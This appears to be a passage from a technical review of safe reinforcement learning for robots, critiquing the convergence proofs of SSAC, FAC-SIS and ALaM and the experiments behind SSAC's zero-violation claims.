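A failure-probability critic is more practical when the robot can recognise a failure, such as a fall or a dropped cube, but has no graded measure of danger. SQRL's results support using one if the robot can practise where failures do little harm. A cost critic makes more sense when the number of unsafe steps matters or the robot may start outside the safe set. Learning the whole cost distribution helps when rare episodes are much worse than the average.

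## What the convergence proofs establish

SSAC trains its policy and its multipliers together, so each is learned while the other keeps changing. Ma and colleagues prove that both converge, and in the FAC-SIS paper they extend the proof to the safety index. The argument depends on updating these parts at very different speeds.

### Fast and slow variables

The proofs use stochastic approximation, the theory of updates that follow a gradient only on average, for example because each update uses a random batch. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and the updates follow the solution of a differential equation. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the weights can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. Step sizes of 1/k, where k counts the updates, meet both conditions.

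When two variables interact, one step size must also become negligible compared with the other. For example, if the policy's step size is 1/k^0.6 and the multiplier's is 1/k, the multiplier's steps are 2.5% as large as the policy's after 10,000 updates, and the ratio keeps falling toward zero. The multiplier then changes so slowly that the policy can settle near its best response to the current value, and the multiplier evolves as if the policy had already settled.

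In the earlier speed example, the speed x changed at a rate of 8 − 2x − λ and λ at a rate of 4(x − 2), and both oscillated. If λ changes at a rate of 0.1(x − 2) instead, a disturbance to the speed shrinks by about 86% per unit of time, while the gap between λ and its final value of 4 shrinks by only about 5%. The speed then stays close to 4 − λ/2, its best value for the current λ, and λ rises to 4 without overshooting.

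### SSAC's theorem in three steps

Theorem 1 in the SSAC paper states that, as the number of updates goes to infinity, the policy weights θ and the multiplier weights ξ converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal pair. Updates to θ lower the Lagrangian L(θ, ξ), while updates to ξ raise it.

Ma and colleagues first hold ξ fixed. They argue that the errors in the policy's gradient average to zero and have bounded variance, and that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights. This lets them replace the updates with the differential equation

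θ̇ = −∇_θ L(θ, ξ).

Along its solutions, L falls at a rate of ‖∇_θ L‖², so the policy can stop changing only where the gradient is zero. If the weights reach the edge of their permitted region, a projection keeps them inside, and L still never increases.

The second step assumes that the policy has already converged to θ*(ξ), its limit for the current multipliers. The error from this assumption vanishes because the policy updates faster than the multipliers. Gradient ascent on L then brings the multiplier weights to a local maximum, provided that they start close enough to it. The printed proof has a minus sign that would make the multipliers descend instead, and the function it uses to measure progress also has the wrong sign. Reversing both signs corrects the proof.

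The multiplier update does not account for how changing ξ changes the best policy. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) justifies the same omission with Danskin's theorem. At the best policy, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on L, so the slope of L with respect to the multipliers is the same whether or not the policy changes with them.

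In the third step, Ma and colleagues show that the limit is a local saddle point, which means that

L(θ*, ξ) ≤ L(θ*, ξ*) ≤ L(θ, ξ*)

for all nearby θ and ξ. The right-hand inequality holds because θ* is a local minimum. For the left-hand one, they argue that the policy meets the safe action condition in every state and that complementary slackness holds, so every penalty λ(s)·F(s) is zero. Other multipliers could only make L smaller because no F(s) is positive.

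The second step relies on a theorem from Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation. The theorem requires that, for each ξ, the policy's weights converge to the same point from any starting values. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the policy, so every minimum has many copies. These copies are harmless, but there can also be minima with different behaviour, and the policy could jump from one to another as the multipliers change.

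### The third timescale in FAC-SIS

Theorem 10 in the FAC-SIS paper adds the index parameters σ, n and k as the slowest variables. The multipliers' learning rate must become negligible compared with the policy's, and the index parameters' learning rate must become negligible compared with the multipliers'. For a fixed index, the proof repeats SSAC's three steps. On the slowest timescale, the policy and multipliers have already settled, so gradient descent on the Lagrangian brings the index parameters to a local minimum.

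The proof also allows for gradient clipping, which FAC-SIS uses in practice. The algorithm shortens any gradient longer than 1 to length 1, so no step can be longer than the learning rate. Clipping lets Ma and colleagues drop SSAC's requirement that the policy weights stay in a bounded region.

They neglect one term in their error bound on the incorrect grounds that a change in the policy does not affect the gradient for the index. For example, when the robot is 1 m from the pillar and moving at 1 m/s, the derivative of F with respect to k is −0.1 times the braking level, which depends on the policy. The mistake is harmless because the term shrinks to zero anyway as the policy settles.

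A more important limitation is that a local minimum need not be a valid index. The theorem does not show that the violations J(φ) reach zero, although the paper's introduction describes the result as convergence to valid certificates. J(φ) can't reach zero if, in some visited state, no choice of σ, n and k would leave a safe action.

### Local optima and the speed of convergence

Both theorems establish only local optimality. A policy that steers a robot past a pillar on the left may be locally optimal even if the route on the right is shorter, because no small change to the path gets the robot to the other side. Both theorems also describe only the limit of infinite training, and they give no rate of convergence and no bound on violations during training.

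The convergence proofs do apply to the final policy, the one an engineer would deploy. Many guarantees for average limits cover only a mixture, which picks one of the policies from training at random. When the step size in the speed example was 4, the speed alternated between 4 and 0 forever. The mixture has an average speed of 2, which meets the limit, but half of its policies exceed the limit by 2.

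Explicit convergence rates for the final policy now exist for average limits. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method with one policy update per multiplier update reaches an error of ε in about 1/ε^3.5 policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent falls to 2 + 3/2^K, or 2.375 for K = 3. The method needs a good initial policy, which it obtains by solving the first policy problem accurately.

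Lu and colleagues add an entropy term to the reward so that each multiplier has a unique best policy. Their proof covers policies stored as tables and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising term. It allows only a finite number of constraints, each of which limits an average. It therefore doesn't extend to SSAC, which has a neural policy and a constraint for every state.

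### Learning rates, critics and old data

The SSAC paper prints the key assumption about learning rates backwards. It gives β_θ = o(β_ξ), which means that the policy's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the multipliers'. The accompanying text and the proof require the opposite, which the FAC-SIS paper states correctly. The printed order could not work because the fast variable must be able to settle while the slow one is fixed, and if a fixed policy breaks the condition in some state, the multiplier for that state keeps growing.

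The rates in the experiments fit the intended order for most of training. SSAC updates the policy every 3 gradient steps and the multipliers every 12. Dividing the learning rates by these intervals gives the following values per gradient step.

| | Start of training | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.0000100 | 0.0000052 | 0.00000033 |
| Multipliers | 0.0000042 | 0.0000023 | 0.00000042 |
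| Multipliers relative to policy | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.25 |

The order reverses only after about 98.6% of training, but the theory requires the ratio to approach zero, and it never falls below 0.4. FAC-SIS starts with a much clearer separation, with its multipliers' learning rate at about 4% of the policy's, but its ratio also ends at 1.25. These ratios are only a rough guide because both algorithms use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

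A fixed ratio can be small enough in practice, but how small it must be depends on the problem. In the speed example, the oscillation disappears once λ changes at a rate of (x − 2) or slower. If the reward were ten times flatter, λ would have to change a hundred times more slowly. The learning rates also stop shrinking at a small positive value, and *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* notes that with a fixed step size, the multiplier's error stays bounded but doesn't vanish.

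The proofs also treat the critics as fully trained. This is a mild assumption for SSAC's Q_c, whose labels don't depend on the policy, but the reward critic's targets change as the policy changes. Ma and colleagues argue in the FAC-SIS paper that a bounded critic error doesn't prevent convergence. Even if they are right, the error changes which policy training converges to. If Q_c is always 0.02 too low, the robot at 1 m and 1 m/s learns to brake at about 1.56 m/s² instead of 1.74 and violates the condition by 0.02.

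*Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) avoids this assumption by giving the critic, the actor and the multipliers separate step sizes. Its analysis covers a finite number of training steps. But its critic is linear in fixed features, and its constraints are again a finite number of limits on average costs.

Replay data cause another mismatch because many transitions in the buffer come from earlier policies. Ma and colleagues treat the buffer as a sample from the current policy, and so conclude that the gradient errors average to zero. The actor's loss uses fresh actions, so only the states are out of date. If early policies spent more time near pillars, those states get more weight than they would under the current policy. This weighting can change the result because the states share a network. It would hardly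 matter if every state had its own independent multiplier, which would settle at the same value however often training used that state.

### How a zero gradient can hide a violation

The third step of SSAC's proof has a more serious gap. Multiplier training stops when the total gradient, the average of F(s)·∇_ξ λ(s) over states, is zero. Ma and colleagues suppose that one state still violates the condition, so F(s) is positive there. They write the total gradient as that state's term alone, observe that it isn't zero, and conclude that training can't have stopped. But terms from other states can cancel it. The FAC-SIS proof repeats this argument.

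Suppose the robot is always 1 m from the pillar and approaches at either 1 m/s or 0.5 m/s, with equal probability. The multiplier network has a single weight m and outputs λ = m·v, where v is the closing speed. Its gradient is zero when

1 · F(1 m/s) + 0.5 · F(0.5 m/s) = 0.

With the same reward for gentle braking as in the earlier example, the policy and the multiplier both stop changing at m ≈ 0.104.

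| Closing speed | λ | Braking | F | Contribution to the gradient, before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.104 | 0.39 m/s² | 0.147 | +0.147 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.052 | 0.20 m/s² | −0.294 | −0.147 |

The faster robot brakes at less than a quarter of the required 1.74 m/s², yet further training would change neither the policy nor the multiplier. Complementary slackness also fails, because the slower robot has a positive multiplier despite being safely within the limit. The policy is unsafe even though it is at a saddle point of the Lagrangian for this small network.

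With a separate multiplier for each speed, λ would keep rising at 1 m/s until the robot braked hard enough. SSAC's network is far more flexible than m·v, so the cancellation may be small in practice. But the network has finitely many weights for infinitely many states, and the proof does not bound the remaining violations. A valid proof would have to assume that the network can represent any multiplier function, or that the states' gradients can't cancel.

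The argument also assumes that the total gradient is zero at the limit. If the projection holds the multiplier weights at the edge of their permitted region, training can stop while the gradient still points outward.

### ALaM's global result

In their 2026 proof for ALaM, Zhang and colleagues instead treat the multipliers as a function on the state space, without a network. In each round of updates, the policy minimises the augmented Lagrangian exactly, and then λ(s) moves exactly to its target in every state.

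The key step is to show that the policy that minimises the augmented Lagrangian with the old multipliers also minimises the ordinary Lagrangian with the new ones. In the speed example with ρ = 4, the first round gave a speed of 2.67 and λ = 2.67. The best speed for that λ without the quadratic penalty is 4 − 2.67/2, which is again 2.67. Because of this property, the multipliers never move further from any optimal solution. In the example, the optimal λ is 4, and the distance to it falls from 4 to 1.33, 0.44 and 0.15 over three rounds.

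The first theorem shows that the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal solution. Weak convergence means that the average over any fixed region of states converges, though the value in a single state may not. For example, the functions 1 + sin(kx) converge weakly to 1 as k grows, but their values still range between 0 and 2. The second theorem shows that if any subsequence of the policies converges weakly, its limit is safe and globally optimal. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate.

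Convergence to a global optimum is a much stronger result than SSAC's convergence to a local one, but it requires stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that the policy reaches an exact minimum between multiplier updates and that the targets are matched exactly. In practice, the policy takes a fixed number of gradient steps between updates, and a network only approximates the targets. The proof also requires F to converge whenever the policies converge weakly. This is a strong condition, because a sequence of policies can converge weakly to actions that none of them takes. For example, policies that alternate between braking at 0 and 3 m/s² on ever narrower strips of states converge weakly to braking at 1.5 m/s².

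The most restrictive assumption is that the return is concave in the policy and the constraint is convex. ALaM's constraint, the cost value, can violate the convexity assumption. Suppose the robot starts 1 m from the pillar, moving toward it at 1 m/s, and brakes at a constant rate until it stops. If it brakes at just above 0.71 m/s², it never enters the forbidden zone and its cost value is 0. If it brakes at just below that rate, it stops inside the zone and stays there, which gives a cost value of nearly 90 with γ = 0.99. The cost value is therefore not convex in the braking rate, because a convex function can't jump in the interior of its domain.

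The usual way around this is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, because discounted return and cost are linear in these frequencies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many state-wise constraints, so they assume convexity instead.

Convexity alone doesn't ensure that an optimal multiplier exists. Theorems of this kind usually also assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet every constraint with a margin. Zhang and colleagues do not state this condition, and it can't hold for a cost value with a limit of zero, because costs are never negative. Suppose the constraint function in the speed example is 0 up to x = 2 and (x − 2)² above it. For any finite λ, the best speed is 2 + 2/(1 + λ), which is still too fast, so λ grows without bound. The tolerance of 0.1 in ALaM's experiments allows a policy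 to meet the constraint with a margin.

SSAC's constraint would fit some of these assumptions better. If the index has n = 1, the robot's next φ is linear in its braking, so F is convex in the policy, and F can be negative. But the return would still have to be concave.

### When no multiplier gives the right policy

Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, where the best penalised score, minimised over the multiplier, equals the best return under the constraint. If this minimum is higher than that return, there is a duality gap, and no multiplier leads to the best safe policy. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the expected highest cost in a run can leave such a gap even when Slater's condition holds.

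In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 and end the run, or take a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and continue. It ends the run with probability p at each step. With γ = 0.9,

return = (8 − 4p) / (0.1 + 0.9p) and expected peak cost = (1 − p)/2.

If the limit is 0.4, p must be at least 0.2, and the best return is about 25.7. But for any multiplier, the penalised score is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The lowest value of this maximum is 64.8, at a multiplier of 152, where both extremes score the same. Training would therefore tend to swing between a policy that breaks the limit and one that earns only 4. (The paper has a sign error that makes the multiplier −152, but the 64.8 is correct.)

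An agent that uses p = 0 in 80% of runs and p = 1 in the rest achieves the same 64.8 as its average return and meets the limit of 0.4 on average. So the gap comes from requiring a single policy that randomises the same way at every step.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues direct this criticism at Yu and colleagues' method, which uses a reachability critic and per-state multipliers. The example doesn't apply directly to SSAC, whose constraint covers only one step, but it shows that a return can be far from concave. The return at p = 0.5 is 10.9, while the average of the returns at p = 0 and p = 1 is 42.

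Their alternative has no trained multiplier. It minimises the larger of two numbers: the constraint violation, and the negative return divided by a constant β. If rewards are scaled so that the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, the violation at the optimum is at most ε whenever β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 10,000. They leave the convergence of their training algorithm to future work.

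Strong duality holds in some problems with state-dependent multipliers. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) proves it for a problem where the optimal multiplier depends on the initial state, as in FAC. The proof requires the best achievable value to vary continuously with the constraint limit, and it builds on classical results for constrained Markov decision processes. Continuity alone is not enough, because strong duality fails in the peak-cost example even though the best return there also varies smoothly with the limit.

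### Whether state-wise limits reduce the return

Two theorems in the FAC paper contradict each other unless the best return under a state-wise limit always equals the best return under an average limit. Theorem 8 states that if every possible start state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average. The state-wise limit therefore permits fewer policies, so its best return can't be higher. Theorem 9 states that, under certain convexity assumptions, the best state-wise return is at least as high as the best return under the average limit.

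A state-wise limit and an average limit can lead to different results, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot's preferred speed is 4 from one start state and 2 from another, each with probability ½, and it loses the square of the difference between its actual and preferred speeds. Its cost is its speed, with a limit of 2. Under the state-wise limit, it drives at 2 from both states and loses 4 and 0, an average of 2. Under the average limit, it can drive at 3 and 1, losing only 1 from each state. If the preferred speeds are instead spread evenly between 2 and 4, the average losses are 1.33 under the state-wise limit and 1 under the average limit. The reward is concave, the cost is linear, and a robot that always drives slower than 2 stays strictly below the limit.

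The error in Theorem 9 comes from a lemma about minimising a convex function f(x, y) over y. Ma and colleagues state that the result is concave in x, but it is convex. For example, minimising x² + y² over y gives x², which is convex. The proof then applies Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with its value at the average point. This inequality has the opposite direction for convex functions, so the proof's chain of inequalities does not hold.

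The correct order is that the state-wise return is at most the return under the average limit, as Theorem 8 implies. This also follows directly from the Lagrangians. When a multiplier function takes the same value in every state, the state-wise Lagrangian is identical to the one for the average limit. Maximising over all multiplier functions therefore gives a value at least as high as maximising over constant ones. Under strong duality, each maximum is the negative of the corresponding best return, so the state-wise return cannot be higher.

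FAC's higher returns on the walking robots therefore can't come from the state-wise limit itself. They more likely come from its different learning algorithm, or from baselines that had not reached their own optimum.

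## What the experiments with SSAC measured

The convergence proofs don't establish how often a trained policy breaks the safety rule, so the practical case for SSAC depends on its experiments. Ma and colleagues reported three in 2021: robot navigation in Safety Gym, a simulated road junction, and a test with a real vehicle controller connected to the driving simulator. Ma, Liu and colleagues published the journal version, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Safe Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in 2025.

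### Safety Gym

A simulated point robot had to do its task in four settings with different obstacles, and each setting had five training runs. The index had η = 0, n = 2, k = 1 and σ = 0.04, as in most of the pillar examples above. Three of the four baselines, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, set the limit on total cost to zero. The fourth, PPO-ISSA, corrected PPO's actions with the implicit safe set algorithm, using a simulator.

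SSAC broke the distance rule early in training, and then its cost rate (the share of steps with a safety cost) fell to zero. The rates of the three zero-limit baselines stayed slightly above zero. SSAC gave up some reward for safety, as one would expect, since a robot that is allowed to clip a hazard occasionally can take shorter paths.

PPO-ISSA is the more informative comparison because it uses the same kind of index. Its rewards were similar to SSAC's, so most of the lost reward probably comes from obeying the index rather than from learning Q_c from data. SSAC reached these rewards without a simulator to query. But PPO-ISSA is designed to avoid violations from the first training step, a harder goal that SSAC isn't designed to meet.

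The comparison with the other three baselines is harder to interpret because SSAC differs from them in its underlying learner, its per-state multipliers, its replay buffer and its safety signal. It also receives a formula for combining distance and speed into a measure of danger. Any of these could account for part of the difference in results.

### What "zero violation" means

Ma and colleagues averaged the cost rate over the last 20 episodes of each of the five runs, or 100 episodes per setting. If a policy breaks the rule in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance that all 100 are clean is (1 − p)^100. This is 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 clean episodes rule out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes would still have 100 clean ones 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean episodes.

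Even the 3% figure is too low, because it treats the 100 episodes as independent when they come from only five trained policies. To judge how reliably training produces a safe policy, we have just five observations, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Pooling all four settings would give 20 runs and lower this limit to about 14%, if pooling them is acceptable.

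The figure of zero violations also refers to the end of training. A method can reach a low final rate after many earlier violations, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report the two separately in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*. On a cart-pole task, their proposed method had a cost rate of 0.00% in testing but 1.77% over the whole of training.

The cost counts violations of the distance rule, so a cost rate of zero does not show that the policy meets the safe action condition in every state.

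### The simulated junction

In the second experiment, a car had to cross a junction among other vehicles controlled by the traffic simulator SUMO. The experiment represented each vehicle as two circles, one at the front and one at the rear. Each nearby vehicle added four constraints, one for each distance between its two circles and the car's two circles. The experiment left out PPO-ISSA because SUMO can't reset its vehicles.

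Here SSAC's cost rate remained at about 0.5%, short of the "zero-constraint-violation policy" in the paper's title. Ma and colleagues attribute this to other simulated vehicles driving into SSAC's car after it had stopped.

That is plausible, and the index shows why stopping doesn't help in such a case. Suppose the minimum distance between two circles is 3 m and another car approaches the stopped one at 5 m/s. With SSAC's parameters, φ reaches zero at a distance of 3.75 m. To keep φ from rising over the next 0.1 s, the stopped car would have to accelerate away at about 26 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. The safe action set is empty, so the multiplier can grow indefinitely without changing anything.

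But this explanation doesn't rule out a fault in the policy. The middle of a junction may be a bad place to stop, and a policy could learn to wait somewhere else. A one-step condition does little to encourage this, because the other car doesn't affect the condition until φ gets close to zero.

Setting k = 1 may also have caused collisions. This value is probably too small for the closing speeds at a junction, so there may have been no safe action under the index even when the other drivers behaved well. Sorting the collisions by whether SSAC's car was moving at the time would help separate the two explanations.

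### A real controller with noisy measurements

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues ran the trained policy on a real vehicle controller, with a simulated road and simulated traffic. They added sensor noise at five levels.

Unlike an ordinary simulation, a test like this runs the network on the hardware that a car would carry and sends commands and measurements between two machines. Delays matter for safety because, at a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by half a metre during a delay of 0.1 s.

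Noise is a particular problem for an index with n = 2, because squaring the distance magnifies measurement errors. In the example with the stopped car, φ is zero at 3.75 m. An error of 0.1 m in the measured distance shifts φ there by about 0.75, as much as an error of 0.75 m/s in the closing speed. At 10 m the same distance error shifts φ by 2, but this rarely matters because φ is far below zero there.

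Noise also makes the predicted change in the index harder to interpret. The policy alone chooses the commands during such a test, so the output of Q_c is used only for monitoring. When Q_c is computed from noisy measurements, its output can be negative during a real violation or positive when there is none. The simulator's true positions are better evidence of whether the car stayed safe.

### What the tests left out

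Ma and colleagues did not measure how accurate the index-change critic was. They could easily have done this in simulation, and the most useful check would include actions that the policy no longer takes.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) gives an example of such a check. It uses each method to classify initial states as safe or unsafe, then measures how many of the states classified as safe really were safe, and what fraction of all states were classified as safe. Both numbers are necessary because a method can avoid dangerous mistakes by classifying almost every state as unsafe. The same measurements could be made for SSAC on state-action pairs, using the sign of Q_c to classify each pair.

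The experiments also didn't test SSAC without the critic Q_c. A clean ablation would keep soft actor-critic, the multiplier network and the replay buffer, and replace Q_c with a cost critic whose limit is zero. Without that comparison, the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the index. The FAC-SIS experiments suggest that the critic isn't sufficient on its own, since the same kind of training with φ0 as the index had a poor safety record.

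The Safety Gym robot was a point with simple dynamics, so the results provide little evidence about robots with many joints, where the effect of an action on distance is more complicated. The controller test used simulated vehicle dynamics rather than a physical car.

### Later tests of a one-step index constraint

The FAC-SIS paper comes closest to repeating the SSAC experiments. In it, Ma and colleagues tested a hand-made index, which in effect meant running SSAC with a larger σ. These runs did not reach zero violations everywhere, which suggests that SSAC's result depends on the parameters.

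Yu and colleagues ran the most direct later test of the one-step constraint, using it as a baseline for their reachability critic. In their drone experiment, the drone controlled by the index version flew above the upper height limit because the index formula counts some states beyond the limit as safe.

The parameters (σ = 0.1, n = 2, k = 1 and η = 0.1) also left the drone little room within the limits. When the drone hovers, φ is at or below zero at heights between about 0.82 and 1.18 m, but also anywhere above about 1.82 m. Inside the permitted band, the drone may not approach the nearer limit faster than 0.15 m/s, even from the middle, which makes it hard to follow a circle.

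The Safety Gym results are harder to dismiss. The test used a point robot, a car and Doggo, a four-legged robot with many joints and 12 action variables. The violation rate of the version that used the safety index fluctuated near zero but did not settle at zero.

A lack of caution was probably not the cause, because their index would permit the robot to approach the pillar at only 0.39 m/s from 1 m away, while SSAC's permits 0.87 m/s. However, this version used PPO, which has no replay buffer, so it is more a test of the constraint than of SSAC as a whole. It also estimated distance and relative speed from simulated lidar and a speedometer.

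Benchmarks have mostly left SSAC out, in one case for a stated reason. In 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared safe learners, including FAC with a cost critic, on six tasks. They excluded hand-designed costs because these rely on task-specific knowledge and are sometimes impractical in complex tasks. That rule is reasonable for a general benchmark, but it excludes the information SSAC is designed to use.

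Their results still mostly support SSAC's main argument, the claim by Ma and colleagues that a 0/1 cost rarely leads to zero violations. With a 0/1 cost, FAC's final cost rate ranged from 0.02% to 6.33% across the tasks. Their own method trains a policy with a fixed penalty and then corrects each action with up to 20 gradient steps on the cost critic. It reached 0.00% on the cart-pole task, which shows that zero violations are possible with a 0/1 cost, and between 0.17% and 1.49% on the other five. However, the methods had a small tolerance of 0.1 on discounted cost, so they weren't required to reach exactly zero.

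There appear to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 that use SSAC as a baseline, apart from whatever the journal version itself contains. Recent papers choose other opponents:

- *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight Safety Gymnasium tasks and compares its methods with CPO, a variant of it, and three off-policy learners.
- *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian and trust-region methods as the two dominant kinds of model-free safe learning, and adds a reachability filter.
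- *EigenSafe* picks plain soft actor-critic and two methods that predict safety over many steps.
- *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tests against CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and four newer methods.

The last of these reports current results on a task close to SSAC's, in which a simulated car had to reach a goal among obstacles. The new method had an episode violation rate of 0.48% and a return of 28.61. FRI, a competing off-policy method built on soft actor-critic, had a violation rate of 6.56% and a return of 30.71. It is unknown whether SSAC would do better, because its own results come from a different robot and from too few episodes to distinguish a 0.48% violation rate from zero. At that rate, 100 episodes would all be free of violations about 62% of the time.

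The index constraint itself is still in use, as in the 2026 emergency-braking study by Yang, Zheng and colleagues.
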